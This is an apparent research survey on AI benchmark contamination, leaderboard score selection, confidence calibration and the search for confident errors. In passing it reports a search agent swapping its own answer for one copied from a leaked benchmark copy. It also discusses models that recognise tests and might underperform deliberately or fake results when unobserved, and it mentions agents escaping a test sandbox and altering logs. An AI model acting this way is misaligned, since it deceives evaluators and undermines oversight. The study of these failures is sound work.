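An agent that opens the simulator's code gets the answer during the run. A model can also bring the answer with it, because the item or something close to it was in its training data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five kinds of leak. For the enzyme item, they would look like this:

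- Direct: the training data contain the item itself, perhaps translated or partly reworded.
- Derivative: they contain the paper from which the author took the rates.
- Temporal: the item asks for a prediction, but the training data already contain the result.
- Distributional: they contain so many similar inhibitor problems that the model can follow the pattern without the intended reasoning.
- Acquired: the model finds the answer during the test, for example on the web.

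Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping the items secret prevents only direct leaks. That is slightly too strong, because secrecy also keeps an agent from finding an item online, as long as nobody has posted it. The agent could still find the source paper, or an answer key that someone left in the test environment.

### Paraphrased copies and tuning

Developers usually filter their training data by looking for passages that match test items nearly word for word. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched public data used to train the model Olmo 3 for the same tasks in different words. They found equivalents for 76% of the problems in CodeForces and all the problems in MBPP, two programming benchmarks. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

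The researchers then trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the other half, which the model had never seen in any form. When they mixed in copies at a more realistic rate of four per 10,000 training items, scores on unseen items still rose by 10–11 points. The gains mostly didn't extend to related benchmarks, so the model had apparently learned something specific to the test. The researchers found no copies of MuSR in the original Olmo data. Their experiment demonstrates the effect such copies can have, but it doesn't measure how inflated Olmo's published scores are, and it didn't include science questions.

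Developers can also produce this effect deliberately. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, objects that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed prompts and a model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

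### Finding the answer on the web

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents from the company Perplexity. On about 3% of the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark with its answers from Hugging Face. One agent worked out its own answer, then replaced it with the one in the copy.

The 15% fall that NIST cites comes from this study. It is the drop in accuracy only on the affected questions from three benchmarks when the researchers blocked Hugging Face. About 3% of the questions were affected, so the score on a whole benchmark changes by about half a point. Other sites may also have helped the agents. Scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* were lower when the agents could only use pages dated before the benchmark's release, which suggests that later copies and discussions of the questions had raised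 the scores. GPQA scores hardly changed under any restriction, even with no web access.

Date restrictions are also unreliable. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues searched for information on questions about events that had since been decided, using Google's date filter to exclude pages from after a cutoff date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page still contained important information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page directly revealed the answer.

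*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used medical benchmarks and 149 biology and chemistry questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. It reports that leaks inflated scores on those 149 questions by up to 4%. This seems to be the gap between the agent Tongyi DeepResearch's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions where the search results included no site likely to host the benchmark. The agent may have scored lower on those questions because they were harder.

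The agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, and it got all three right. These leaks raised its score by at most about two percentage points, unless the detection method missed other cases. Wang and colleagues didn't repeat the questions with the leaking pages blocked. Turning off web search lowered the score to 15.4%, but that also prevented legitimate research.

Leaks can be common and still have little effect on a score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without it.

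### How can outsiders detect a leak?

Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data, so they look for signs of a leak in the model's answers. One method is to write a parallel set of new questions, of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones, and check whether the model scores lower on them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites GSM1k, a re-creation of a school mathematics benchmark, on which accuracy fell by up to 8%. A drop can also mean that the new questions are harder, and the lack of a drop doesn't rule out a leak. In the MuSR experiment, scores rose equally on seen and unseen items, so comparing the two would not have revealed the leak.

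Another method is to ask about events that happened after the model's training data ends. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests search agents with questions based on facts from the previous 90 days. The Decoder reports that every model scored below 2% without web access. With web access, they scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, an older test of the same type, although people found the two about equally hard. Part of this gap comes from the loss of ordinary background knowledge, so it doesn't measure leakage alone.

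Questions based on material newer than a model's training data can still follow a familiar template, and they go out of date as developers train new models. The difference between scores before and after a cutoff also depends on how the questions are worded. Zhang, Dev and colleagues found in *Test of Time* that scores on model-written questions and fill-in-the-blank questions from the same material could change very differently over time.

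Some benchmark builders put a marker string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that AI developers can recognise the files and exclude them from training data. If a model can reproduce the string, text containing it was probably in the training data. According to the blog tianpan.co (2026), the base version of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both reproduced the string from the benchmark BIG-Bench. Even if that is right, the models might have learned the string from a page that quoted it, without seeing the questions. The method also misses copies without the marker. Han and colleagues found that people had cut the strings out of *Humanity's Last Exam* and GPQA before reposting the benchmarks.

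Evaluators can also change an item's names or numbers while keeping its logic. If all the rates in the original enzyme item are a fifth lower, the correct prediction falls from 50 to 40, so a remembered answer of 50 is wrong. Angulo and colleagues cite work in which models that did well on word problems often failed after such changes. They recommend choosing the changes before scoring and reporting results for both the original and altered items. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 original items and 80 of 100 altered ones. The 10-point gap has a standard error of about 5, so it is probably not due to chance, but it could come from harder arithmetic in the altered items. A model that has practised many inhibitor problems may show no gap.

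### The best of ten equal models

A clean test can still give a misleading score if the developer runs it many times and publishes the best result. Suppose ten versions of a model are equally good, and each has an independent 50% chance on every one of 100 science questions. The standard error of each score is 5 points. On average, the highest of ten such scores is about 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

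expected best score ≈ 50 + 1.54 × 5 ≈ 58%

There is also a one-in-four chance that at least one version scores 60% or more. The extra 8 points are luck, and the chosen version would average 50% on fresh questions. If the versions really differ in ability, the winner is probably better than most of the others, but luck still inflates its score.

Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. According to the paper's summary, testing ten versions in a simulation raised the best score by about 100 points, but the main text gives about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena objects that the researchers chose the simulation's spread between versions arbitrarily. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the effect disappears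 as new votes come in.

The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replies, correctly, that the difference is within the margin of error, but a company that publishes only the better of two such scores can still get a higher rank from that error. With the margins in this experiment, publishing the best of ten equally good versions would gain a company roughly 15 to 20 points. That is much closer to Arena's estimate than to 100, but enough to change a model's rank when scores are close together.

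Arena also says that any company may test as many versions as its capacity allows, under a policy it published in March 2024. It says it only publishes scores for models the public can use. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, points out that a company can still choose its top scorer for release. As a partial remedy, Arena now plans to mark a released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes if the company tested more than ten versions in parallel. Singh and colleagues want a stricter rule that makes every submitted version's score permanently public. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but that doesn't affect whether their argument against selection is sound.

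### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Secret items | Training on the items or finding them online | Leaks through source papers and familiar templates |
| Newly generated items | Recalling a particular answer | Training on the generator's pattern |
| Retiring used items | Relying on items after years of exposure | Leaks before retirement |
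| Outside administration | The developer choosing a favourable set-up | Leaks from training data or during the run |
| Registered runs | Hiding poor results | Unregistered practice on similar items |

When an evaluator tests a model on its developer's servers, the developer receives the secret test items. Singh and colleagues note that companies hosting their own models receive every prompt Arena sends them. The evaluator therefore needs to either get the developer's agreement not to keep the items or train on them, or run the model on separate computers.

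Before a registered run, the evaluator records the model version, the items, the permitted tools and the number of attempts, and then publishes the result whatever it is. Registration would expose the nine discarded versions in the example, unless the developer could test them elsewhere first.

Each run also needs its own check for answers the AI obtained during the test. Angulo and colleagues propose attaching a short disclosure form to every score, with "unknown" allowed as an entry. None of the 41 documents in their audit addressed all five kinds of leak, although the people classifying the documents often disagreed. Reviewing logs and blocking network access help, but a capable agent may get around both. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into outside systems, and investigators found altered logs.

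### Secrecy and outside checking

FutureHouse could challenge answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* because it could read them. When only a test's builders can see the answer key, mistakes in the key may go uncorrected for years, and a developer whose model is marked wrong can't tell whether the model or the key is at fault.

One compromise is to give independent experts confidential access to the items. Another is to publish a random sample of the items and retire them. Suppose a builder releases 50 of 500 items and outside experts find five wrong answer keys. The estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 18%. This would rule out an error rate of 30% but wouldn't identify the wrong keys among the 450 items that remain secret.

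Builders can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the answer key before the first run. This is a short code computed from the file that would change if the file did. Outsiders can use it later to confirm that nobody adjusted the key to suit a result, but not to check that the answers in the key are correct.

### What if the model knows it is being tested?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and agent runs and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It scored them by AUROC, which here is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of ordinary use. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest.

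Superficial differences may have made the tests easier to recognise, since the test records were mostly short questions and many of the other records were coding sessions. The results also show only that models can recognise tests when asked, not that they consider whether they are being tested unprompted or act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns against treating these as a single ability.

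Merely recognizing a test of scientific ability does little to distort a model's score. The model can't work out the fifth rate just from knowing that the enzyme item is an exam question, and human students also know when they are taking an exam. The score becomes misleading if the model deliberately underperforms or uses its knowledge of the test to cheat. The model might also assume that every exam question has an answer, and name a mechanism when it would have told a chemist that the data don't show which one is right.

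Recognition is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour, which are meant to show what a model does when it isn't being examined. An agent might report a failed measurement honestly in a test but invent a result in a laboratory where it expects nobody to check. A good honesty score is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary use than a good score on calculating rates. Evaluators can check for this by presenting the same data once as an exam question and once as a routine request from a chemist. If the answers differ, the cause may be recognition or the change in wording.

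## How is confidence measured, and does it track correctness in science?

When a model tells a chemist that an inhibitor is competitive, the chemist wants to know how likely that answer is to be right. Evaluators can estimate this probability with several methods, which require different kinds of access to the model and can give different estimates for the same answer.

### Five signals of confidence

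The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model, even one the evaluator can reach only through a company's website. But many models use only the top of the scale. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, models routinely stated 90–100% confidence and were right far less often than that. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in that range, so its percentages are little help in choosing which answers to check. Claude Fable 5's percentages were more spread out.

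A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and internally computes a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice item, the probability of the token "B" measures the model's confidence in option B. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints results for GPT-4 on such items. The model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after its initial training on text, but less closely after the reinforcement learning that followed.

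The probability a model assigns to a free-form answer depends on the wording as well as the claim. If a model splits its probability between "competitive" and "it blocks the active site", each answer gets a lower probability, although both describe the same mechanism. Sehwag and colleagues note that methods of combining token probabilities often fail to capture uncertainty about the claim itself, and that companies usually don't give outsiders access to the probabilities. Open models don't guarantee access either. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with downloadable weights, but the cloud service used for the tests returned empty probability fields on every call.

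An evaluator without token probabilities can ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. This takes more computation, and the model has to run with some randomness or it will mostly repeat itself. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement shows that the model was guessing. But when they asked it ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, and the correct answer is 1. If a model makes the same mistake every time, this method will measure high confidence in a wrong answer.

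Counting agreement is difficult when every answer has different wording. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers about the inhibitor, of which six mean "competitive" and four "noncompetitive". The entropy is 3.3 bits if each wording counts as a separate answer, but grouping them by meaning reduces it to 0.97 bits, about the uncertainty of a coin toss. If all ten meant "competitive", the entropy would be zero even if that answer were wrong. The grouping can also be wrong, for instance if it puts "competitive" and "partly competitive" together.

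A probe is a small program trained to predict whether a model's answer will be correct. It uses the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing the question. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that activations contain information about correctness. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, so the evaluator usually has to work for the developer or use an open model. Training a probe also requires many answers already marked right or wrong. If those answers come from textbook chemistry, the probe may learn to recognize easy questions and fail on research questions.

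### Three ways to score confidence

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and resolved nine of them.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
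| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

**Calibration error** is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, as in the table, and weights each bin by its share of the answers:

calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k and N is the total. For the conjectures, the result is 51 percentage points. *Humanity's Last Exam* and *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science proofs, both use a version that squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. On this table, this version gives 52 points.

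The **Brier score** works on single answers, so it needs no bins. If p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. The model scored 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% confidence every time. It would have scored about 0.09 by stating 10% every time.

A model can't expect to improve its Brier score by misreporting its confidence. If an answer has a true chance q of being correct, stating p gives an expected score of

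q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the best choice is p = q.

**AUROC** measures only ranking. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model scored 0.714, so its estimates were useful for ranking even though they were far too high. A mathematician who checked only the 26 conjectures it rated at 70% or more would have found six of the nine successful proofs. The AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes.

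### Perfect calibration with 45 confident errors

Suppose a model answers 900 science questions, each with 95% confidence, and gets 855 right. Its calibration error is zero because its accuracy is also exactly 95%, but it has still made 45 confident errors.

Now suppose 40 of those errors are in one slice of 100 questions, such as those where the inhibitor experiments took place on two different days. Accuracy is 60% in that slice and 99.4% on the other 800 questions. In the laboratory where a mistake loses twenty days, skipping the check wastes an average of eight days per question in the slice, not the one day calculated from overall accuracy.

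Suppose the same model gave the same answers, but with 60% confidence in the slice and 99.4% elsewhere. Its calibration error would still be zero, but its AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.91 and its Brier score would improve from 0.048 to 0.032. Both measures improve when a model's confidence separates its risky answers from its safe ones. They don't identify the slice, so an evaluator has to look for it by comparing error rates between groups of questions.

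### Do models know which experiments they can predict?

Sehwag and colleagues tested this with *SciPredict*, their set of 405 tasks that involve predicting experimental results. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, compared with about 20% for human experts. For each task, models and experts also rated their confidence, the difficulty and the feasibility from 1 to 5. Feasibility means how predictable the result is without running the experiment.

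The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the tasks they considered least feasible to about 80% on those they considered most feasible. Sehwag and colleagues report that the models' accuracy stayed at around 20% whatever ratings they gave. If that is right, a laboratory could act on an expert's most confident predictions but couldn't use a model's ratings to pick out its correct ones. They call this a difference in calibration, but a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular probability, so they tested something closer to how well the ratings rank predictions.

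The human sample was small. The percentages given for the experts' degrees and fields fit a group of 39 people, about three quarters of whom had doctorates. Their overall score of 20.25% equals 82 correct answers out of 405, which suggests one expert answer per task. If experts were right on 80% of the tasks they rated most feasible, they gave that rating to at most about 100 tasks, since they had only 82 correct answers in total. If they gave it only ten times, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 49% to 94%. Even the lower end is far above their overall score, so experts probably can recognise predictable experiments, but their true accuracy on these tasks could be far from 80%.

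Some of the experts' success may come from recognising difficult question formats. On average, they rated the feasibility of numerical questions at 2.4 and got 9% right, and rated multiple-choice questions at 3.0 and got 27% right. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern, with average ratings of 2.0 and 3.2 and scores of 14% and 34%.

The paper's tables also show that accuracy was not flat across feasibility ratings for every model. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 10% of the tasks it rated 1 for feasibility, 21% of those it rated 2, 31% of those it rated 4 and 25% of those it rated 5. The figure for rating 1 comes from only about 15 tasks, but the figures for ratings 2 and 4 come from more than 120 tasks each. So the model's ratings contained some information about its accuracy, though it was wrong on more than two thirds of the tasks even at the rating where it did best.

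The models were also more accurate on tasks that *experts* considered feasible. The tasks therefore contain clues to how predictable they are, but the models' own ratings mostly don't reflect them. A laboratory could have an expert decide which of a model's predictions to take seriously.

When o3-mini wrote its own background notes before predicting, its accuracy fell from 19.8% to 15.0%, while its average confidence rose slightly, from 4.38 to 4.46. Background notes written by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points on average, while the models' confidence stayed roughly the same.

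Most of the paper's authors worked at Scale AI, which sells expert-written data to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in showing that models still lack something experts have. The data and code are public, so others can check the result. The models tested were out of date by late 2026.

### Can a reader tell from the wording?

Most users never ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, so they have to judge it from how an answer sounds. Sadi and colleagues gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with the main subject removed. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the incomplete questions. When they did answer an incomplete question, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the full questions.

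Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers and 88.9% of correct ones contained no hedge, such as "I think" or "might". If answers are classed only as hedged or unhedged, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between these shares, or about 0.57. Sadi and colleagues report 0.56 using three levels. A reader who trusted unhedged answers would do only slightly better than one who ignored the wording.

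The title *Wrong with Confidence* slightly overstates the result. The unhedged answers were mostly plain statements, and only 2.1% of wrong answers used assertive words such as "definitely". Nobody measured the models' confidence as a number, so these errors don't count as confident errors if that means confidence above a fixed threshold. The models were also told to be concise, which may have discouraged hedging.

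The two raters at first agreed only moderately about the wording (κ = 0.50). After rereading the definitions and rescoring the shared sample, they agreed on every answer in it. The exact percentages therefore depend on how the raters applied the definitions. Most of the questions were general knowledge or clinical facts, so the results are only indirect evidence about scientific reasoning.

### How overconfident are leading models?

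On *Humanity's Last Exam*, models state a confidence with each answer. Zhai and colleagues compared these figures with accuracy before and after they corrected the benchmark:

| Model | Accuracy, original | Calibration error | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 40 | 46.8% | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 45 | 43.3% | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 55 | 38.8% | 46 |
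| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 56 | 48.2% | 49 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 73 | 29.0% | 63 |

A wrong answer key makes a model look overconfident. If the model gives the right answer with 95% confidence and the key is wrong, the evaluator records a confident error. Correcting the key lowered calibration error for most of these models by about as much as it raised accuracy. The models' confidence probably changed little, and the improvement came from marking their answers more fairly. Most of the calibration error remained after the correction.

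Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy in the table but a much larger calibration error than Claude Opus 4.6. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 private questions, also found that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. More reasoning effort and larger models generally helped, but newer models weren't always better.

Several models on that benchmark were reasonably accurate but had worse Brier scores than a random guesser who states the true chance of being right. In an invented example with four-option questions, a guesser who always states 25% confidence scores 0.19. A model that gets 60% right but always states 95% scores a worse 0.36, because each error adds 0.90 to the sum that is averaged.

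Two models had better Brier scores than the one human tester in *ConfidenceBench*, while the experts in *SciPredict* were much better than the models at judging their own predictions. These results don't necessarily conflict. *ConfidenceBench* used multiple-choice questions, and the Brier score rewards knowing more answers as well as being well calibrated, so a model can beat a person on it with worse calibration. *SciPredict* asked about new experiments, where models have fewer familiar patterns to help them recognise a hard case.

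Findings also differ on how informative a model's confidence is. It was useful for ranking conjectures, weakly related to accuracy for some models in *SciPredict*, and nearly uniform for GPT-5.6 Sol in the agent audit. The tasks, models and ways of asking all differed, so a laboratory can't assume that confidence that was informative on one kind of question will be informative on another. It would have to test this on questions like its own.

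### Does right-or-wrong scoring reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess partly because tests reward it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining, however unlikely the answer is to be right.

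Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40. The second guesses on those 40, gets 10 right, and scores 70 instead of 60. A developer who chooses the model with the higher score will choose the one that gave 30 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular evaluations, and nine of them, including GPQA and *Humanity's Last Exam*, scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

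They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns zero. Answering then pays off when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The −pt on each side cancels, leaving p > t. To get the highest score, a model should answer exactly when its confidence is above the threshold.

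At t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and the model that guesses scores 70 − 30 = 40, against 60 for the one that abstains. At t = 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, which matches the 90% threshold in the chemist's laboratory. (For t = 0.75, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds, as in Hugging Face's card game.)

Kalai and colleagues also argue that a model would make errors after its initial training even if the training text contained none. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, and many of them appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model to answer at least about 20% of birthday questions incorrectly. They use scoring to explain why later training doesn't teach the model to say that it doesn't know.

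#### Objections and later tests

The derivation correctly describes the best strategy for a test-taker, but Kalai and colleagues didn't train a model under different scoring rules to see whether it guessed less. Benchmark scores are also separate from training rewards, though they influence training when developers reward a model in the same right-or-wrong way or keep whichever version scores best. The paper doesn't measure how strong that influence is.

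A penalty also can't help a model that misjudges its chances of being right. In the slice where the invented model states 95% confidence and is right 60% of the time, it will still answer at a threshold of 0.9 and lose an average of three points per question. The score would expose the problem, which right-or-wrong scoring would not, but the model would need better confidence estimates to avoid the loss.

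The threshold is partly arbitrary because the consequences of a mistake differ between laboratories. Kalai and colleagues accept this and argue that announcing the threshold matters more than choosing the perfect one. Evaluators could run the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises. They would also have to report how many questions it answered, since a model that always abstains scores zero and outranks any model with a negative score.

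Three answers (right, wrong and "I don't know") are also too few for much of science. For example, the best reply to the dataset without day 2 controls is a partial answer, and an essay can contain one false claim among twenty true ones. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of case, but their rule doesn't cover how to score them.

Later results fit parts of the argument but don't test all of it. Sadi and colleagues found that models answered about two thirds of questions whose main subject was missing, as we would expect if training had taught them to guess. But training on users' preferences could have the same effect, because users tend to prefer an answer over a clarifying question. Models can abstain when the instructions call for it, as they did in Ren and colleagues' study of solution hacking.

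Hugging Face's card game comes closer to a direct test because models lose points for wrong guesses. Some models still guessed too early and others too late, so penalties alone evidently don't make a model answer at the right level of confidence. The game didn't test whether training with such penalties would improve their timing.

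## How are confident errors found?

Checking answers at random is a slow way to find confident errors. In the invented set of 900 answers with 45 errors, an expert would check 20 answers on average to find one. An expert who knew that 40 of the errors were in the 100 questions about two-day inhibitor experiments could check only those and find an error in every two or three answers. Usually nobody knows where the errors are concentrated, because nobody thinks of "two-day experiments" as a category until the errors turn up.

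Confident errors are hard to spot from the answers alone. The invented model stated the same confidence every time, and the wording of real models' answers is not much help either. Sadi and colleagues found that when models answered questions whose main subject was missing, only 27 of 471 answers stated an assumption or mentioned the gap. Finding these errors therefore requires something besides the model's stated confidence and wording, such as an answer key, an expert, or a second question to compare with the first.

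### Paying people to beat the machine

Researchers were already looking for confident errors in 2011, when *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost) studied programs that classify web pages so that advertisers can keep their ads away from hate speech. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any. Suppose a program correctly classifies 95% of pages with hate speech and 95% of pages without it. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 contain hate speech and the program misses one of them, so a reviewer has to read all 20,000 to find one miss. Reviewers can find more errors by checking the pages on which the program is least certain, but then they skip the confident errors.

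Attenberg and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to submit pages that the program would get wrong. In the first version, workers waited minutes or hours for someone to check a page, so they couldn't tell whether they were doing well. The researchers then showed them the program's classification immediately. Workers responded by submitting the easiest errors to find, which were harmless pages that the program had flagged. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the program was wrong. In the final version, each kind of error was a separate task, and the bonus rose with the program's confidence, up to 50 cents for an error made with 100% confidence. Workers kept the bonus only if trusted reviewers confirmed the error.

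For hate speech, 27% of submissions exposed errors, compared with 9% of pages that reviewers sampled evenly across the confidence range. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the program had been 100% confident that the page was harmless, so about one submission in 15 exposed such an error.

The comparison is biased in the workers' favour, because they saw the program's verdict before deciding what to submit and nobody counted the pages they discarded. The errors they found also had something in common, which may matter more than the yield. A new classifier trained on some of these errors did well on the rest, but poorly on errors from the reviewers' sample. The workers had apparently found whole areas of error that the usual check missed.

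A developer can run the same scheme with scientists and a language model, paying the scientists more for a question the model gets wrong at 95% confidence than for one it gets wrong at 60%. But a scientist whose answer key is wrong could also collect the bonus, as could happen with the prizes for *Humanity's Last Exam*. A second expert should therefore solve the question, without seeing either answer, before anyone gets paid. This check makes the search expensive. If each question cost $830, like the tasks in *SciPredict*, and one in 15 exposed a fully confident error, each such error would cost over $12,000 to find.

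### Searching groups of similar cases

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, use a program to choose which cases people should check. In their example, a classifier is trained only on black dogs and white or brown cats. It may learn to classify by colour, and if so it will confidently label white dogs as cats.

The method first takes all the cases that the classifier confidently called "cat" and sorts them into groups with similar features and similar confidence. One group of photos turned out to be mostly white chihuahuas, another white cats and a third brown dogs. The second step is to spend a limited number of human checks on these groups. The program checks one case from each group, and from then on it picks the group with the highest value of

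average reward so far + √(2 ln N / n)

N is the total number of checks and n is the number in that group. The reward is 1 for a confident error and 0 for a correct answer, minus a small penalty for the person's time. Suppose the program has made 50 checks. Ignoring that penalty and an adjustment for groups that are running out of cases, a group with 4 errors in 10 checks scores 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28, and a group with no errors in 2 checks scores 0 + 1.98 = 1.98. The program checks the second group next because two correct answers are too few to rule out confident errors there.

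In the photo experiment, the program soon stopped checking white cats and kept checking dogs until no chihuahuas were left. When it could check 20% of the confident cases, it did better than random checking and better than checking the least confident cases. But conditions were favourable, because in three of the four datasets the researchers had removed whole groups from the training data, so the errors were bound to cluster. "Confident" also meant only 65% confidence or more.

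The method can only find groups that the recorded features describe. If the chemist's records don't include dates, no program can find the group "two-day experiments". A person might think of it, and *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* uses both programs and people. A program works out simple rules that approximate when the classifier is confident, and people look for cases where those rules give the wrong answer. For the enzyme, the rule might be "if the rate halves at every substrate concentration, answer 'noncompetitive'". A chemist who reads that rule may well think of another cause, such as a weak batch of enzyme.

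In 2021, Google invited the public to find photos that image classifiers confidently misread. Android Police's *machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels* (2021) distinguishes "rare" cases, which may be absent from a model's training data, from "tricky" ones, such as a familiar object at an odd angle. A question about an enzyme could be rare because the mechanism is unusual, or tricky because the mechanism is ordinary but the controls are misleading.

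### Weak slices in existing results

A developer who already has thousands of graded answers can find the kinds of questions a model does badly on without commissioning new questions. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) have a language model describe in a phrase the ability each question tests. A program groups questions with similar descriptions, then keeps dividing the groups until it reaches single questions. The language model then writes a description of each group. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry problems that need trigonometry.

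The program works down this tree and tests whether accuracy in each group is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a group only if all its larger subgroups are weak too, so it doesn't report "algebra" when the problem is with abstract algebra. Two earlier methods required about 8 and 20 times as much language-model use to find 20 weaknesses on MATH.

EvalTree finds groups of questions with low accuracy, whether or not the model was confident. To find confident errors, an evaluator could build the tree only from questions the model answered with above 90% confidence, then look for groups with accuracy below 90%. Some of these groups will be flukes, because Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of tests. The evaluator therefore has to test each group again on new questions.

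A model's weak result on one group of questions may also reflect a fault in the evaluation. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on questions about communication in sensitive contexts. Zeng and colleagues read the questions and found that many were toxic requests, and that voters had preferred the models that complied.

### Contradictions between twin items

Twin items can expose a confident error even if nobody has worked out the answers. Suppose a model predicts a rate of 50 for both the original enzyme item and its twin, with 95% confidence each time. If those confidence levels were accurate, an average of 1.9 of the two predictions would be correct, but the correct answers differ, so at most one prediction can be. The evaluator only has to be sure that the changed fact changes the answer. With a simulator, they can produce thousands of pairs and send experts only those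 where the model's two answers can't both be right. This method misses pairs where the model gives two different wrong answers.

The reverse check is to reword a question without changing its correct answer. If the model then gives a different answer, at least one of the two is wrong. But how much answers vary between rewordings seems to be a weak signal by itself. *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models* (Sahoo, 2026) used this variation to sort questions into ordinary ones, harder ones, and ones that combine two fields and were meant to exceed the model's knowledge. It sorted 44.9% of them correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. This also tested whether variation could identify types of question, not whether it could find wrong answers.

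### When a definition is missing

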